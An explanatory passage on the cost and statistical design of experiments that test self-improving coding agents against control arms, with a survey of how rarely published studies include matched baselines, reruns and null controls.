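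The $3,000 for one run is not unusual, though. In *RHO* (2026), a coding agent evolves programs that control robots. The main run cost $2,821 and produced a program that succeeded in 490 of 700 trials. The best program written in a single pass succeeded in 210 and cost at most $3.19. The main run's budget would have paid for more than 880 such passes, so even a small part of it could have funded a repeated-attempts arm.

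A group with less money can drop arms, starting from the bottom of this table:

| Arms, added one at a time | Total cost | Question the study can now address |
|---|---|---|
| Loop and single-attempt reference | $15,750 | Is the upgraded agent better than the starting agent? |
| Repeated attempts | $30,750 | Would retries have done as well for the same money? |
| Memory | $45,750 | Does stored experience explain the gain? |
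| Curation | $60,750 | Did the repeated rounds matter? |
| Random acceptance | $75,750 | Did choosing by score matter? |
| Swarm | $90,750 | Would a team have done as well? |

A study can drop the swarm first because independent copies of the agent do much the same thing as repeated attempts. It can drop random acceptance next, since the held-out test already keeps lucky development scores out of the final result. The order should change with the claim. A study of a loop that builds teams of agents needs the swarm, and a paper about a new selection rule needs random acceptance more than a memory arm. A study that drops an arm should not make the claim that depends on it.

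The repeated-attempts arm also needs fewer runs than the others. It learns nothing, so its results vary less, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points in this example. Cutting it from five runs to two saves $9,000 but raises the standard error of its comparison with the loop only from 1.5 to 1.7 points. Its 20 attempts per task also provide single-attempt scores, so the separate reference isn't strictly necessary.

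Cutting the number of runs for every arm is a worse way to save money:

| Runs per arm | Total cost | 95% interval for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $36,300 | ±12.9 points |
| 3 | $54,450 | ±6.8 points |
| 5 | $90,750 | ±4.4 points |
| 10 | $181,500 | ±2.8 points |

Two runs are common. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), for example, averages its main results over two complete runs, each using eight graphics processors for up to 24 hours. In the invented experiment, two runs could detect only very large differences. If a group can run the loop only once, Chen and colleagues recommend limiting the claim to that run.

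Keeping five runs and halving each budget to $1,500 would cost $45,750. The evidence on how much this weakens the loop is mixed. In *AGL-SKILL*, runs with $25 beat runs with $5 in only two thirds of the comparisons, and by 0.03 on average. But in *Skill∞* (2026), the pass rate rose from 47.5% with one candidate skill to 82.5% with eight. That experiment used only tasks on which the method was already known to work well, so it probably overstates the value of a larger budget. Results at $1,500 may not hold at $3,000, where the order of the arms could change.

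Smaller tasks save the most money. A complete run of one baseline in Peng and colleagues' study cost between $0.48 and $3.06, and they ran each method five times. Ten generations of search in *SelfSearch* cost $4 to $6.50, excluding later evaluation. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports ten runs per condition on each of six small tasks, with a separate program scoring each run on held-out data. At $3 per run, 20 runs of each of the six arms would cost $360. But a loop might behave differently on large repositories, where attempts are longer and feedback is harder to interpret. A sensible plan is to compare all the arms on small tasks first, then run the loop and the strongest other arm on large ones.

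Even the full experiment might not be precise enough to confirm a typical published result. In nine papers that Zeng and colleagues examined, new methods led their strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. If the standard deviation is 3 points, detecting a true lead of that size would take 13 runs per arm, by the formula given earlier for swap tests, and would cost $235,950. Zeng and colleagues estimate that Terminal-Bench, where scores vary more, would need about 23 runs.

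### What researchers do now

None of the 171 results in those nine papers came with an estimate of variance, and only six averaged over more than one run of the method. For a broader survey, Chen and colleagues searched the preprint site arXiv on 17 October 2026 for titles and abstracts that mention recursive self-improvement or a close variant, and found 173 records. They read 124 papers in full and kept the 114 that ran an improvement loop and evaluated the result. Of these, 90 describe their own system as recursive self-improvement.

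An AI assistant read every paper and proposed codes, such as whether the study had a baseline with an equal budget. A person who hadn't seen these codes coded a random sample of 30 papers. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which codes came from the AI, and sided with the person in 174 of them. The AI's codes matched the final codes on 81% of items. Chen and colleagues used the corrected codes for the sample and revised the coding rules for the remaining studies, but nobody individually checked most of the codes for those remaining studies.

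The table compares the 90 studies with the human-checked sample, which has 29 studies after one exclusion. Some studies in that sample don't apply the label to themselves. Kappa measures how well the AI and the person initially agreed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reported in the study | 90 studies (95% interval) | Human-checked sample (95% interval) | Kappa |
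|---|---|---|---|
| A baseline with a matched budget | 37% (27–47) | 34% (20–53) | 0.25 |
| At least two reruns of the loop, independently evaluated | 22% (15–32) | 14% (5–31) | 0.87 |
| A null control | 19% (12–28) | 28% (15–46) | 0.33 |

The figure for reruns is the most reliable because people and the AI rarely disagreed about it. The other two figures depend more on judgment, though the human-checked sample supports the general conclusion that most studies lack these comparisons. A different coder, also unaware of the earlier codes, checked the claims about better improvers. Of the 26 studies that make such a claim, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 report a swap test with equal budgets.

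The search missed papers that use other terms, such as "self-evolving agents", so Chen and colleagues also coded 20 well-known studies that another survey had selected, most of which their search had not found. Matched budgets were even rarer among these studies, at 20%. Evaluated reruns appeared in 25% and null controls in 20%.

The standard behind the 37% is also much lower than the invented experiment's. A study counts if it has one matched baseline, such as the best of several attempts, even if it has no memory, curation or swarm arm. According to the survey's list of codes, 11 of the 90 studies combine a matched baseline with evaluated reruns, and three of those also have a null control.

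*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tests ten configurations under the same settings, including an agent without memory, three kinds of memory and five methods for evolving skills. None of the ten makes repeated attempts on the same budget as the skill-evolving methods, so adding one that does would be useful.
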